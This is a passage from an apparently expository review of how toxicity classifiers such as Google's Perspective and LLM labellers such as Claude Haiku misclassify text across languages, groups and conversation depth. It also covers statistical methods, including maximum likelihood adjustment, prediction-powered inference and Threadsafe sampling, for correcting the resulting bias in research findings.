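Röttger and colleagues (2021) built HateCheck, a collection of short sentences that each test one ability, so a wrong answer points to a particular weakness. Some sentences condemn a hateful statement, some negate one and some use a reclaimed slur. Perspective failed fewer tests than academic models did but struggled with all three of these sentence types. It sometimes flagged too much text about particular groups but was not systematically biased against any of them. The academic models had biases that affected women, disabled people and immigrants. HateCheck did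 not cover dialects or implicit hate.

Rosenblatt and colleagues found shortcomings in Perspective using SASS, their 2022 benchmark. They also ran it on GPT-3, an early large language model, prompted with either a few examples or none. They describe the Perspective evaluation as a test of its new multilingual model, but Perspective may still have been using the older model for English.

Most of these weaknesses persisted in 2024. Counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of the false positives in each of the five services. Negation caused 5% of Perspective's false positives and 2% of Microsoft's, but none of the other services'. Reclaimed language accounted for 10% of OpenAI's false positives and none of Perspective's, though 23% of Perspective's involved slurs in other ways. The two coders had only moderate to substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.61), so small differences between categories mean little.

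The tools missed a lot of hate that contains no slurs. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of such material, and 55% in a set of real posts with implicit hate. In most services, hate against disabled people was among the most often missed. Half of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jews were harmless, but Google's cloud tool flagged 385 of the 400. A researcher who used that tool to compare hostility towards different groups would mainly measure how often people mention Jews.

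### German

In September 2022 Nogara and colleagues scored about 2.7 million randomly selected tweets posted from 11 European countries between 2018 and 2021. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries.

To test whether German text scores higher simply because people are ruder in German, the researchers used a free program to translate a random sample of 10,000 German and Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English, then scored both versions. The German originals typically scored 0.085 higher than their translations, while the Italian ones scored 0.006 lower. Machine translation can soften an insult, but it should then have lowered the scores of the Italian tweets too, unless the program translates German less well than Italian.

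They also scored summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia articles that exist in both German and English. The German summaries again scored higher, although encyclopedia articles contain few insults in any language. The two versions of an article are not exact translations, but that can hardly explain a consistent gap.

The most convincing evidence of a fault in the model is the pattern of its scores. In other languages the scores formed a smooth curve. In German they clustered at particular values, and ten values, exact to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of all scores. Rude users could raise the scores but couldn't produce the same numbers over and over, so the model almost certainly had a fault.

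If a platform removed tweets by their toxicity score, it would on average remove four times as many in German as in English translation. This bias also affects research. Nogara and colleagues mention a study of Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory that found German messages more toxic than English ones, but the difference may be partly or entirely an artefact. The study of YouTube comments after terror attacks classed 5.4% of its German comments as ethnic insults, a higher share than in France and a lower one than in Britain. It is harder to tell whether bias affected this result, because the study used the identity-attack score and Nogara and colleagues tested only the toxicity score.

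Studies of German alone are safer, but not completely safe, because the pile-ups suggest that Perspective added different amounts to different German tweets. If it had added the same amount to every tweet, only ν would differ, and comparisons among German users would still hold. The fault was still present when the researchers scored the vaccine tweets and Wikipedia texts between September and December 2023, a year after the first set.

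In other languages, classifiers can make the opposite error and score abuse too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. This casts doubt on Kirchmair and colleagues' suggestion that their method of combining Perspective's attributes could work across languages. Researchers would at least have to fit new weights to hand-coded comments in each language.

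### Abuse of male and female politicians

Nakka (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender*, examined a million tweets sent to state legislators in all 50 US states in January 2021. Perspective was better at predicting toxicity towards men than towards women. Its performance also differed between racial groups, but less consistently.

Worse performance for women can bias a comparison in either direction. A study will understate the abuse women receive relative to men if Perspective misses more of it, and overstate it if Perspective wrongly flags more tweets sent to women. The tweets may also not be typical, because they date from January 2021, the month of the attack on the US Capitol.

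In a German study, Stoll and colleagues tested BERT, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on more than 24,000 YouTube and X comments about politicians (TU Ilmenau, *New publication in Communication Methods and Measures*, 2025). The models were good at finding open insults but often missed stereotyping and discrimination, particularly when the target was a woman, which suggests that missed abuse is a large part of the problem. These models are several generations old, so current LLM labellers may do better, but researchers would have to check this for men and women separately.

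### Testing whether errors are random or systematic

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reviewed research on whether measures such as bans and warnings reduce online hate speech. None of the reviewed studies that used a ready-made classifier had checked how well it worked on their own data. Ofcom's *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024) therefore explains what such a check should look for. Random errors add noise and make a real effect harder to detect, while systematic errors push the result in one direction and can reverse it.

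Researchers test whether a classifier's errors are systematic by calculating its error rates on a hand-labelled sample, separately for each group they want to compare. The errors are systematic if the rates differ by more than chance would explain.

Measuring the difference in a classifier's false positive rates between two groups can take hundreds of labeled posts per group. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of the harmless posts in one group's sample and 10% in the other's. With 200 harmless posts per group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0 to 10 percentage points, so there may be no gap. With 500 per group, the interval is about 2 to 8 points.

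Ofcom tested Perspective on the HateXplain posts. Its precision was 79%, but it found only 13% of the hate speech. Its ability to separate hateful posts from normal ones varied with the target, and was better for posts about refugees than for posts about Hispanic people.

In the 2024 audit, by contrast, Perspective detected 79% of the hateful posts in the same dataset. The two teams probably used different scores, thresholds and definitions of a hateful post. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues used the highest score among the categories that fitted the dataset, which makes a tool flag more posts. An error rate from another study is therefore of little use unless all these choices match.

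Ofcom compared the groups by AUC, which can miss a bias that shifts all of a group's scores equally. If Perspective added 0.085 to the score of every German tweet, the order of those tweets would stay the same, and so would the AUC for German. Dixon and colleagues partly solved this with the pinned AUC, which is calculated on a group's comments mixed with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset. The group's harmless comments are then ranked against toxic comments from other groups, so a shift in the group's scores can lower the pinned AUC. Researchers who use a threshold should also compare the groups' false-positive and true-positive rates at that threshold.

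### When raters share the bias

All these error rates measure disagreement with the gold labels, which are assumed to be correct. Ofcom concedes that there may be no objective truth about what counts as hate speech, but assumes that people judge it more accurately than a classifier does. If raters make the same mistakes as the classifier, the test can't detect them.

Suppose raters who don't know African-American English see 1,000 harmless tweets in the dialect and wrongly mark 200 as toxic. A classifier trained on such raters' labels flags 300 of the tweets, including 180 of those 200. Its real false-positive rate is 30%. Under the raters' labels, the rate is only 15%, or 120 of 800 tweets, because the other 180 flags count as correct. A better classifier that flagged none of the 200 would be scored as missing 200 toxic tweets.

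The gold labels themselves overstate the toxicity of people who write in African-American English. A correction based on these labels, such as the Rogan–Gladen formula, would build that error into the estimate for the group.

Sap, Card and colleagues found that raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told that it was in African-American English. The reminder may have made raters too lenient, but it also gave them a little knowledge of the dialect, and people who know a dialect are surely better placed to say what its phrases mean. Raters without the reminder therefore probably call too many of these tweets offensive, which would make the published gaps for dialect too small.

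The direction is less clear for missed abuse. Kumar and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ people and people who have experienced harassment flag more comments than other people do, so gold labels from raters outside these groups may leave out abuse that the classifier also misses.

The objection does not affect the swap tests or the comparison of German tweets with their translations, because neither uses gold labels. They require only that "Some people are gay" is no ruder than "Some people are straight", or that a tweet keeps roughly the same meaning in English. They show how far a score moves, but not how many real posts a study would misclassify. Researchers therefore also need tests that use gold labels, with raters who know the group's language.

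### Why outsiders can't trace the cause

Dixon and colleagues could explain the high scores for "gay" because they had the training data. They could count how often the word appeared in toxic comments, change the data and retrain the model. Sap, Card and colleagues could trace the dialect gap because they trained their own classifiers on public datasets. Other researchers can only send Perspective a text and read the score, so they cannot trace its errors this way.

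Researchers can measure a gap between dialects from a classifier's scores, but they can't explain it from the scores alone. Hartmann and colleagues give three possible reasons why Perspective flags too much text in a dialect: who the raters were, what instructions they had, and which texts they saw. Each could produce the same scores, so to separate them researchers would have to collect new labels, either from different raters or from the same raters on different texts, and retrain the model each time.

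Nogara and colleagues investigated the German scores as far as outsiders can. They first suspected letters such as ä and ö, but German tweets with and without such characters had nearly the same median score (0.08 and 0.07), and Swedish, which also uses these letters, showed no clusters of scores. Lee's *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool* reports no clusters in Arabic, Chinese or Japanese texts either.

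They then looked for words that might be responsible, such as "die", a German word for "the". They trained two classifiers to predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of the suspicious scores, and neither did better than guessing. The words most typical of these tweets were very common ones, such as "nicht" (not) and "die", and tweets without them had the same pile-ups. The researchers ruled out the simplest explanations but could not find the cause.

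The remedy depends on the cause. If the raters were biased, the texts need new labels. If the collection of texts was lopsided, it needs more examples, and if there was a programming error, it needs to be fixed. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model for each language and the instructions it gave raters. If Jigsaw doesn't, outsiders will no longer be able even to run new tests once the service closes.

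## How classifier errors change findings and how human labels can correct them

A classifier's errors can make a relationship look stronger than it is. Many researchers tolerate the errors because they believe that errors can only weaken a result, so if measured toxicity still rises with some variable, the real relationship must be at least as strong. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) call this a widespread misconception. The belief holds for simple comparisons in which the errors are unrelated to what the study compares, but not always in other cases.

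### When errors weaken a result and when they create one

Suppose 4% of the posts on a gardening forum and 8% of those on a football forum are toxic, and a classifier has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% on both. It flags 8% of the gardening posts and 11% of the football posts. The errors shrink the difference from four points to three, multiplying it by 0.75, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Errors that occur at the same rates on both forums can hide a difference, but on average they can't create or reverse one.

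Even such errors can lead to exaggerated claims if researchers publish only statistically significant results. An estimate from noisy data has to be large to reach significance, so the published effects will tend to be too large.

The belief fails once a study has a second explanatory variable. Suppose a forum's moderators delete half of all toxic posts and no harmless ones, regardless of who wrote them. A researcher who wants to know whether the moderators are harder on new users compares new users' posts with other users' posts, using only those the classifier labels harmless. The classifier catches 60% of toxic posts in both groups and never flags a harmless one.

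| | New users | Established users |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Toxic posts | 400 | 100 |
| Toxic posts the classifier misses | 160 | 40 |
| Posts it does not flag | 760 | 940 |
| Unflagged posts that moderators delete | 80 | 20 |
| Share of unflagged posts deleted | 10.5% | 2.1% |

Classifier errors can make moderators seem to delete harmless posts by new users five times as often as those by other users, although they treat everyone alike. This can happen even if the classifier misses the same share of toxic posts in both groups. If new users write more toxic posts, more of these are mislabeled as harmless, and deleting them looks like deleting harmless posts. In logistic regression, random errors can also exaggerate an effect.

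Errors that are related to the variables under study, such as Perspective's high scores for German, can push a finding in any direction.

### A false effect of likes

TeBlunthuis and colleagues showed that this happens with Perspective. They used 448,000 news comments from the Civil Comments data, each with the raters' majority label, the number of likes, and whether the comment disclosed an aspect of identity such as race. Perspective matched the human labels for 92% of the comments, with an F1 of 0.79. The conditions favoured Perspective, because the comments resembled its training data.

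They then used a logistic regression to predict whether a comment was toxic from its likes, its disclosure of identity and the combination of the two. Comments with more likes were slightly less toxic when they used Perspective's labels, but likes had no detectable effect when they used the human labels. In a second regression, which predicted disclosure of identity from likes and toxicity, Perspective's errors could instead lead a researcher to dismiss a relationship that the human labels supported.

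The errors were only weakly related to identity. Perspective was more likely to wrongly call comments toxic if they disclosed race or ethnicity, but the correlation was 0.12. The false effect of likes was also small, and with so many comments even a tiny effect is statistically significant. A researcher who considered its size would not have thought it important, but many effects in social science are also small.

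Researchers rarely address how classifier errors affect their findings. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used machine learning to classify texts. While 85% reported measures such as precision and recall, only 19% mentioned that misclassified texts could affect their results, and one study corrected for it. The sample came from four earlier reviews and covers all kinds of text classification, so it may not reflect current practice in toxicity research.

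### Splitting the error into its parts

Yue and Vance worked out exactly how a labeller's errors enter a finding, whether the labeller is a classifier or a large language model. Their result covers any finding that is a weighted sum of labels,

F = Σ wᵢyᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if comment i is toxic and 0 if it is not, and the weights wᵢ add up to zero. A difference between two groups has this form, and so does the slope of a trend. One such slope is the change in toxicity with reply depth, which is 0 for the comment that opens a thread, 1 for a direct reply to it, and so on. The weights for this slope are

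wᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where x is reply depth and x̄ is its average, so comments far from the average depth count most. If a labeller replaces the human raters, the finding changes by

F(labeller) − F(raters) = (TPR − FPR − 1) × F(raters) + S_FP + S_TP

TPR and FPR are the labeller's overall true-positive and false-positive rates. The part containing F(raters) is the shrinkage from the forum example. S_FP is the sum of wᵢ(cᵢ − FPR) over the harmless comments, where cᵢ is 1 if the labeller flags comment i and 0 otherwise. For reply depth, S_FP is positive if the labeller raises more false alarms deep in threads than near the top. S_TP is the sum of wᵢ(cᵢ − TPR) over the toxic comments, and is positive if the labeller catches more of them deep in threads. If the labeller's error rates are the same at every depth, both sums are zero on average. So errors can create or reverse a trend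 only if their rates vary with the structure of the conversation.

A small change in a labeller's error rate can create a false trend. In Yue and Vance's example, 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6, so there is no real trend. The labeller catches 80% of toxic comments at every depth, but it wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at depth 0 and one percentage point more at each further level. For 1,000 comments at each depth, the counts are as follows.

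| Reply depth | Toxic comments | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 45 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 72 | 15.2% |
| 6 | 100 | 80 | 99 | 17.9% |

Toxicity seems to rise by 0.9 points per level, although there is no real trend. The shrinkage is therefore zero. S_TP is also zero, because the labeller detects the same share of toxic comments at every level, so S_FP accounts for the whole apparent rise. The labeller's Cohen's kappa is 0.58, higher than the 0.43 for a single human rater on the Civil Comments data.

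### Claude Haiku and the word "you"

Yue and Vance found the same pattern in a large language model. They rebuilt 270,967 reply threads, containing 1,251,487 comments, from the Civil Comments data. They then gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question and definitions that the human raters had used. They counted a comment as toxic if Haiku labeled it toxic or very toxic.

Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply depth in the raters' labels but rises by 0.93 points per level in Haiku's. The rise in Haiku's labels adds up to 4.7 points between the top of a thread and the fifth level of replies, which is large for a corpus where the raters called only 7.6% of comments toxic. The two slopes differ by 1.05 points. Shrinkage accounts for 0.06 of that difference because it weakens the fall, and S_TP accounts for 0.04. The other 0.94 is S_FP, which comes from false alarms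 that become more common deeper in threads.

The false alarms depend on how often a comment contains "you". Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among comments that the raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more, while a single rater's false alarm rate rose only from 6% to 10%. People use "you" more often when they reply to each other. It appears in 23% of the harmless comments that open a thread and 61% of those six or more levels down. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the false rise with depth disappeared.

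Comments that say "you" may also contain more disagreement, so this comparison doesn't prove that the word itself is responsible. To test the word, the researchers replaced "you" with "they" or "them" in all 24,116 comments that addressed someone in a 5% sample of the articles, and had Haiku label both versions. This removed 67% of the distortion in the depth trend, and all of it when they compared only comments within the same thread. Replacing one second-person word lowered the false-positive rate by 4.8 points, and replacing three lowered it by 13. Putting "you" into harmless replies that had said "they" raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

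Mechanical replacement can produce clumsy sentences, so another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also paraphrased comments in two versions, one with "you" and one without. Among harmless replies at least two levels down the thread, Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases with "you" and 18.1% of those without it.

A harder objection is that insulting someone directly may really be ruder than making the same remark about a third person. The experiment can't rule this out because people didn't rate the rewritten comments. But Haiku also over-flagged comments containing "you" that no rater had marked as toxic or as any kind of abuse, such as an insult. Among comments with no such ratings, its flag rate rose from 8% for those without a second-person word to 43% for those with four or more.

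The raters saw each comment alone and may have missed real hostility that Haiku detected, but this could explain only a small part of the rise in Haiku's false alarms with depth. In the replies that Xenos and colleagues had relabelled with the parent comment shown, toxicity also falls slightly with depth, by 0.13 points per level. The share of apparently harmless comments that the news sites' moderators had rejected does rise with depth, by 0.25 points per level, but this is at most a quarter of the rise in Haiku's false alarms.

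### Attempts to fix the labeller

Showing Haiku the parent comment, to clarify whom "you" refers to, increased the distortion among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. Rewriting "you" also helped less when the model had this context. Where the reply or its parent addressed someone, rewriting the word in both comments removed only 25% of the distortion, so with context the model's scores must depend on more than the pronoun.

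Better instructions didn't reduce the distortion either. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased it by 0.26 points, and letting Haiku reason at length before answering increased it by 0.83. Eight labelled examples slightly improved Haiku's agreement with the raters, from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.27, but increased the distortion by 0.29. A stricter threshold reduced the false rise but didn't remove it.

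The bias would often change a study's conclusion. Yue and Vance drew random samples of articles, each sample containing 10,000 to 100,000 comments, and tested each sample for a trend with depth. Haiku's labels led to a different conclusion than the raters' labels in 70% to 100% of samples, depending on the sample size. In most of these cases, Haiku's labels showed a significant rise where the raters' labels showed no significant trend, but in 48% of the largest samples, Haiku's labels showed a significant rise where the raters' labels showed a significant fall.

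The problem is less serious in some datasets. For Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, the researchers prompted Haiku to detect the type of abuse that each dataset's raters had looked for. It still flagged harmless comments more often if they said "you", but by 3 to 8 points instead of 17. Haiku's errors mainly made the Reddit and Gab trends look smaller. On one set of Reddit threads, for example, hate speech fell by 2.5 points per level in the raters' labels and by 1.2 in Haiku's. In conversations between people and chatbots, second-person words did not affect Haiku's rate of false alarms.

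All the data were in English. Haiku and Sonnet, the only commercial models tested, showed an even steeper false rise, but other companies' models may behave differently. Detoxify, which Yue and Vance used as a stand-in for Perspective, did not produce a false rise on the news comments, so findings about reply depth based on Perspective scores may be more reliable than future findings based on LLM labels.

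### Why agreement doesn't settle the question

Researchers usually justify using a classifier by reporting its agreement with human labels, often as Cohen's kappa. Kappa depends only on how many toxic and how many harmless comments the classifier flagged and how many of each it didn't, so it isn't affected by where in the conversations the errors occur.

In the worked example, the labeller's false-positive rate rises from 5% at the top of a thread to 11% at depth 6, which makes toxicity seem to rise by 0.9 points per level. If the rate fell from 11% to 5% instead, toxicity would seem to fall by 0.9 points per level. If the rate were 8% at every depth, there would be no trend. Kappa is 0.58 in all three cases.

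Yue and Vance calculated the limits on the slope for the news comments by placing the errors where they would distort it most. A labeller that flags as many comments as the raters and agrees with them at a kappa of 0.9 could still produce any slope from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level. At a kappa of 0.5, the range is −3.02 to +7.12.

These are worst cases, and real labellers' errors are not arranged to mislead. On six of the seven sets of comments in the study, labellers with higher kappa distorted the depth trend less, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the direction of a finding. High agreement is therefore useful evidence, but it doesn't guarantee an undistorted result. On Wikipedia talk pages, Detoxify had a kappa of 0.91 but still reduced the measured rise within conversations from 7.3 points per level to 6.7.

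Two checks are more informative. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend testing whether the study's other variables help predict the classifier's output once the human label is known. If they do, the errors are systematic. Yue and Vance suggest a placebo test, which repeats the analysis using only comments that people labelled harmless, so any trend in the flags must come from false alarms. The placebo trend was 1.02 points per level of thread depth for Haiku and 0.01 for a single human rater. Both checks need human labels from across the range of the variable under study, so enough of the labelled comments must come from deep in the threads.

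### Dividing by the error rates

Researchers can also use human labels for a sample to correct the finding. The simplest correction divides the finding by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which reverses the shrinkage. This is the prevalence correction applied to a difference or a slope. For the two forums, it gives 3 / 0.75 = 4 points, the correct answer.

Dividing the slope by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate is valid only if the error rates are the same everywhere. When they aren't, the division also enlarges the part of the finding that the errors created. In the worked example, the average false-positive rate is 8%, so the corrected slope is 0.9 / (0.80 − 0.08) = 1.25 points per level, which is further from the true value of zero than the uncorrected 0.9. Haiku caught 65.1% of the toxic news comments and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the harmless ones,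 so its slope of 0.93 is divided by about 0.46. This more than doubles the slope, to 2.02 points per level.

The correction failed in many other cases too. Yue and Vance simulated it with 2,000 randomly chosen human labels for 471 combinations of labeller, dataset and finding. The correction moved the estimate further from the raters' value in 56% of the cases where they could compute it. They also checked the coverage of the 95% confidence intervals, which is how often the intervals contain the true value and should be 95%. For the median combination, coverage was 0%. More labels would not have helped, because they make the interval narrower without moving it to the true value.

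### Modelling the errors

TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose maximum likelihood adjustment, which lets the classifier's error rates vary with the variables of interest, such as likes or reply depth. The researcher specifies two models and fits them together. The main model gives the probability that a comment is toxic, given those variables. The error model gives the probability that the classifier flags a comment, given those variables and whether the comment is really toxic.

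For a comment with a human label y, a classifier output c and other variables x, the two models assign the observed data the probability

P(y | x) × P(c | y, x)

For a comment without a human label, the method adds up both possibilities:

P(toxic | x) × P(c | toxic, x) + P(harmless | x) × P(c | harmless, x)

Suppose the main model gives a comment a 5% chance of being toxic, and the error model gives a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% for comments of this kind. The probability that the classifier flags the comment is then 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0875. The computer multiplies such probabilities over all comments and searches for the settings of both models that maximize the product. If the researcher uses toxicity to explain something else, such as whether a comment is deleted, they need a third model for how common toxicity is.

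TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared this method with three others on simulated data, with 100 to 400 human labels and classifiers that were only 72% to 74% accurate. Only this method came close to the true values in all four scenarios, which covered random and systematic errors in either the outcome or an explanatory variable. It also worked on their Perspective example, with human labels for a random 10,000 of the 448,000 comments.

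The method depends on a correct error model, so its estimates remain biased if the model leaves out a variable that affects the errors. For example, a researcher who studied reply depth with Haiku but left depth out of the error model would be assuming equal error rates at every depth, as the division does. The confidence intervals can also be too narrow when there are few human labels, and the method needs more labels when toxic comments are rare.

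### Random sampling in place of an error model

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents another approach, design-based supervised learning, which doesn't require the researcher to know anything about the errors. Its guarantee comes from how the researcher chooses comments for human labelling. Each comment must have a known chance of selection greater than zero.

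The researcher has people label the selected comments, then trains a model to predict the human label from the classifier's output and other information. To avoid testing the model on its own training data, the researcher divides the comments into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others. Every comment then gets a corrected value,

ỹ = g + (R / π) × (y − g)

where g is the prediction, π is the comment's chance of selection, and R is 1 if a person labelled it and 0 otherwise. These values replace the toxicity labels in the final analysis.

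Suppose people label a random 100 of 10,000 comments, so π is 0.01, and the model gives a toxic comment a prediction of 0.3. The comment's corrected value is 0.3 if it isn't selected and 0.3 + (1 − 0.3) / 0.01 = 70.3 if it is. The average over repeated random selections is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 70.3 = 1, the correct label. Any other prediction also gives an average of 1, and for a harmless comment the average is 0. A bad prediction therefore makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

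In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals based on uncorrected labels from a 90% accurate labeller contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested their correction method on 500 texts labelled for toxicity, using Flan-UL2, an older language model that agreed with the human labels on only 57% of the texts. Estimates of the share of toxic texts based on the model alone were off by 35 percentage points. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimates had almost no bias, and their confidence intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time.

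Adding the model's scores barely improved the estimates. The corrected estimates had a typical error of 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for estimates from the 100 human labels alone, so TeBlunthuis and colleagues' advice to start with human labels is sensible. If these labels already answer the research question, the researcher doesn't need a classifier, and if they don't, the researcher can use the same labels to correct the classifier-based estimates.

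To use the method, researchers need the whole collection of texts at the time of labelling. They can't use a sample of this year's posts to correct a study of next year's, and the method doesn't improve the label of any comment that nobody has read. Researchers can still use it on old Perspective results after the service closes if they kept the texts and the scores.

### Prediction-powered inference

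Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) rest *Prediction-Powered Inference* on the same principle, which survey statisticians had long used. To estimate the share of toxic posts, the researcher takes the labeller's average over all N unlabelled posts and subtracts its average error on n posts that people have labelled:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(unlabelled posts) − (1/n) Σ (f − y)(labelled posts)

Here f is the labeller's output and y is the human label. The 95% confidence interval is

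estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ²(f − y) / n + σ²(f) / N)

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. Because N is usually huge, the width of the interval depends almost entirely on how much the errors vary and on the number of human labels.

Suppose a classifier flags 6.4% of a million posts as toxic. People label 1,000 other posts, chosen at random, and find that 50 are toxic. The classifier flagged 42 of those 50, but it also flagged 18 harmless posts. It therefore flagged 60 posts in the sample when 50 were toxic, an overestimate of one percentage point. Subtracting that point from 6.4% gives a corrected estimate of 5.4%, give or take 1.0 point. The human labels alone would have given 5.0%, give or take 1.4 points.

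The human-labelled posts must be a random sample from the same population as the rest, and the classifier must not have been trained on them. Researchers can do similar calculations for medians and regression slopes.

If the labeller is poor, the method can do worse than human labels alone, because the labeller's errors vary more than the human labels do. With Haiku's error rates on the news comments, the interval for the share of toxic comments would be about 1.6 times as wide as one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the predictions by their quality, so that poor predictions have little effect on the estimate.

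According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), using a classifier's output alongside human labels reduces the number of human labels needed by roughly R², the share of the variation in human labels that the output explains. For the news comments, Haiku's error rates imply an R² of about 9%, so a study that needed 1,000 human labels would still need about 910. The best classifiers in Yue and Vance's study have an R² of about 50%, which would cut the number to around 500, but they had partly learned from the same raters' labels.

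### Choosing which comments to label

Researchers usually apply *PPI++* and design-based supervised learning to a sample in which every comment has the same chance of selection. This works well for estimating a simple average but can be inefficient for estimating a trend. In estimating how toxicity changes with thread length, for instance, comments in short threads carry the most weight, but a few hundred randomly chosen comments may include only a handful of toxic ones from those threads.

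Yue and Vance designed a procedure called Threadsafe to choose comments more efficiently. It selects each comment with a probability roughly proportional to

|wᵢ| × √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

where wᵢ is the comment's weight in the finding and pᵢ is its predicted probability of being toxic. A comment twice as far from the average reply depth is twice as likely to be selected for a study of depth. At equal weight, a doubtful comment with p = 0.5 is 3.6 times as likely to be selected as one with p = 0.02, because a human label for the doubtful one provides more information.

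The researcher first scores all comments with the labeller and some free classifiers. People label a pilot sample that uses up 10% of the budget, and a model learns from these labels to predict the rest. The remaining labels are bought in four equal rounds, with a new version of the model after each. At least a tenth of each round is spread evenly over all comments, in case the model is confidently wrong about some of them. The final estimate is

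Σ wᵢpᵢ + Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) / πᵢ

where the second sum covers only comments labelled by people after the pilot, and πᵢ is the comment's chance of selection. (Pilot comments simply keep their human labels.) Because the researcher knows these chances, the estimate of a trend is unbiased even if the labeller is useless or designed to mislead.

Yue and Vance tested the procedure on collections in which every comment already had a human label, so they knew the right answers. They ran 500 simulated studies for each combination of method, labeller, collection and budget. The table shows the average coverage of the 95% intervals for trends, with the lowest coverage for any combination in brackets.

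| Method | 250 human labels | 1,000 to 8,000 human labels | Width of Threadsafe's intervals relative to this method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% (92%) | 94.9% (92%) | – |
| Design-based supervised learning | 93.1% (79%) | 94.4% (87%) | 0.75 |
| *PPI++* | 89.1% (55%) | 93.8% (68%) | 0.63 |
| Human labels alone, equal chances | 90.3% (59%) | 94.2% (80%) | 0.51 |

All the methods do well on average with at least 1,000 labels, but those that give every comment an equal chance of being labelled sometimes fail badly. Yue and Vance invented one of the methods, Threadsafe, and tested it partly on collections they had also used to choose its settings. Its coverage was just as good for four classifiers they had not used to develop it, which makes it less likely that they had tuned it to the test. The comparison also favours Threadsafe because it was built for findings such as trends with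 thread length, where the equal-chance methods work worst.

The budgets are affordable, but the resulting estimates are not very precise. For the trend with reply depth on the news comments, the typical interval was ±1.34 points with 250 labels, ±0.54 with 1,000 and ±0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels are enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93 points per level, but even 8,000 can't distinguish the raters' fall of 0.12 from no trend. Studies of whether toxic comments attract toxic replies need more labels, typically 8,000 to 16,000 to detect a labeller's distortion, because people have to label both the comment and the reply.

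Each of these labels is a majority vote. Buying one rating per comment is cheaper but makes the intervals about 1.5 times as wide. Threadsafe also sends raters the comments most likely to be toxic or doubtful, so they see more abuse than they would in a random sample.

### Labels of the wrong construct

Each of these corrections treats the human labels as the truth. At best, they recover the result that the same raters would have produced by labelling every comment under the same instructions, including any mistakes the raters share. TeBlunthuis and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes error-free human labels. Researchers could in theory model the raters' errors as well, but since nobody observes the true values, this requires further assumptions that are hard to test.

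Even accurate human labels can lead to a wrong finding if the raters labeled a different concept from the one being studied. On Gab, raters looked for hate speech and found that it falls by 1.95 points with each level of replies. Yue and Vance asked Haiku about toxicity in the same conversations and found almost no trend, a rise of 0.24 points per level. Some of this difference comes from Haiku's errors, but some may be real, because people can insult each other without attacking a protected group. A researcher who used the hate speech labels to correct Haiku's toxicity labels would get a fall of about 1.95 points and might report that toxicity declines as conversations on Gab go on. That figure would be right for hate speech, but measuring the trend in toxicity requires human labels for toxicity.

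## Comparing toxicity over time

A trend over several years is harder to measure than a trend within a conversation, because the classifier may itself change in the meantime. A toxicity trend can move for four reasons:

- People write more or less abuse, which is what the researcher wants to know.
- The provider changes the classifier, so the same texts get different scores (instrument drift).
- People word their abuse differently, so an unchanged classifier catches more or less of it (language drift).
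- Platforms, moderators and authors delete posts, so the posts a researcher can collect differ from the posts people wrote.

### A fall in toxicity that never happened

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts in 2018 and 10,000 in 2024, and 5% of each year's posts are toxic. In 2018 the classifier catches 80% of the toxic posts and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. The table adds three changes one at a time.

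| Situation | Toxic posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Posts collected | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 400 | 285 | 10,000 | 6.9% |
| A new version wrongly flags only 2% of harmless posts | 400 | 190 | 10,000 | 5.9% |
| New slang also cuts the true-positive rate to 70% | 350 | 190 | 10,000 | 5.4% |
| Moderators also delete 100 toxic posts before the researcher collects the data | 280 | 190 | 9,900 | 4.7% |

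Measured toxicity falls by almost a third, although people are as abusive as before. The last row assumes that moderators delete obvious and subtle abuse equally often. If moderators instead find posts with a classifier similar to the researcher's, they mostly delete the ones the researcher would have flagged, and the flag rate drops to 4.4%.

The flag rate depends on the toxic share of the posts that remain to be collected, which is

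q = p·s₁ / (p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀)

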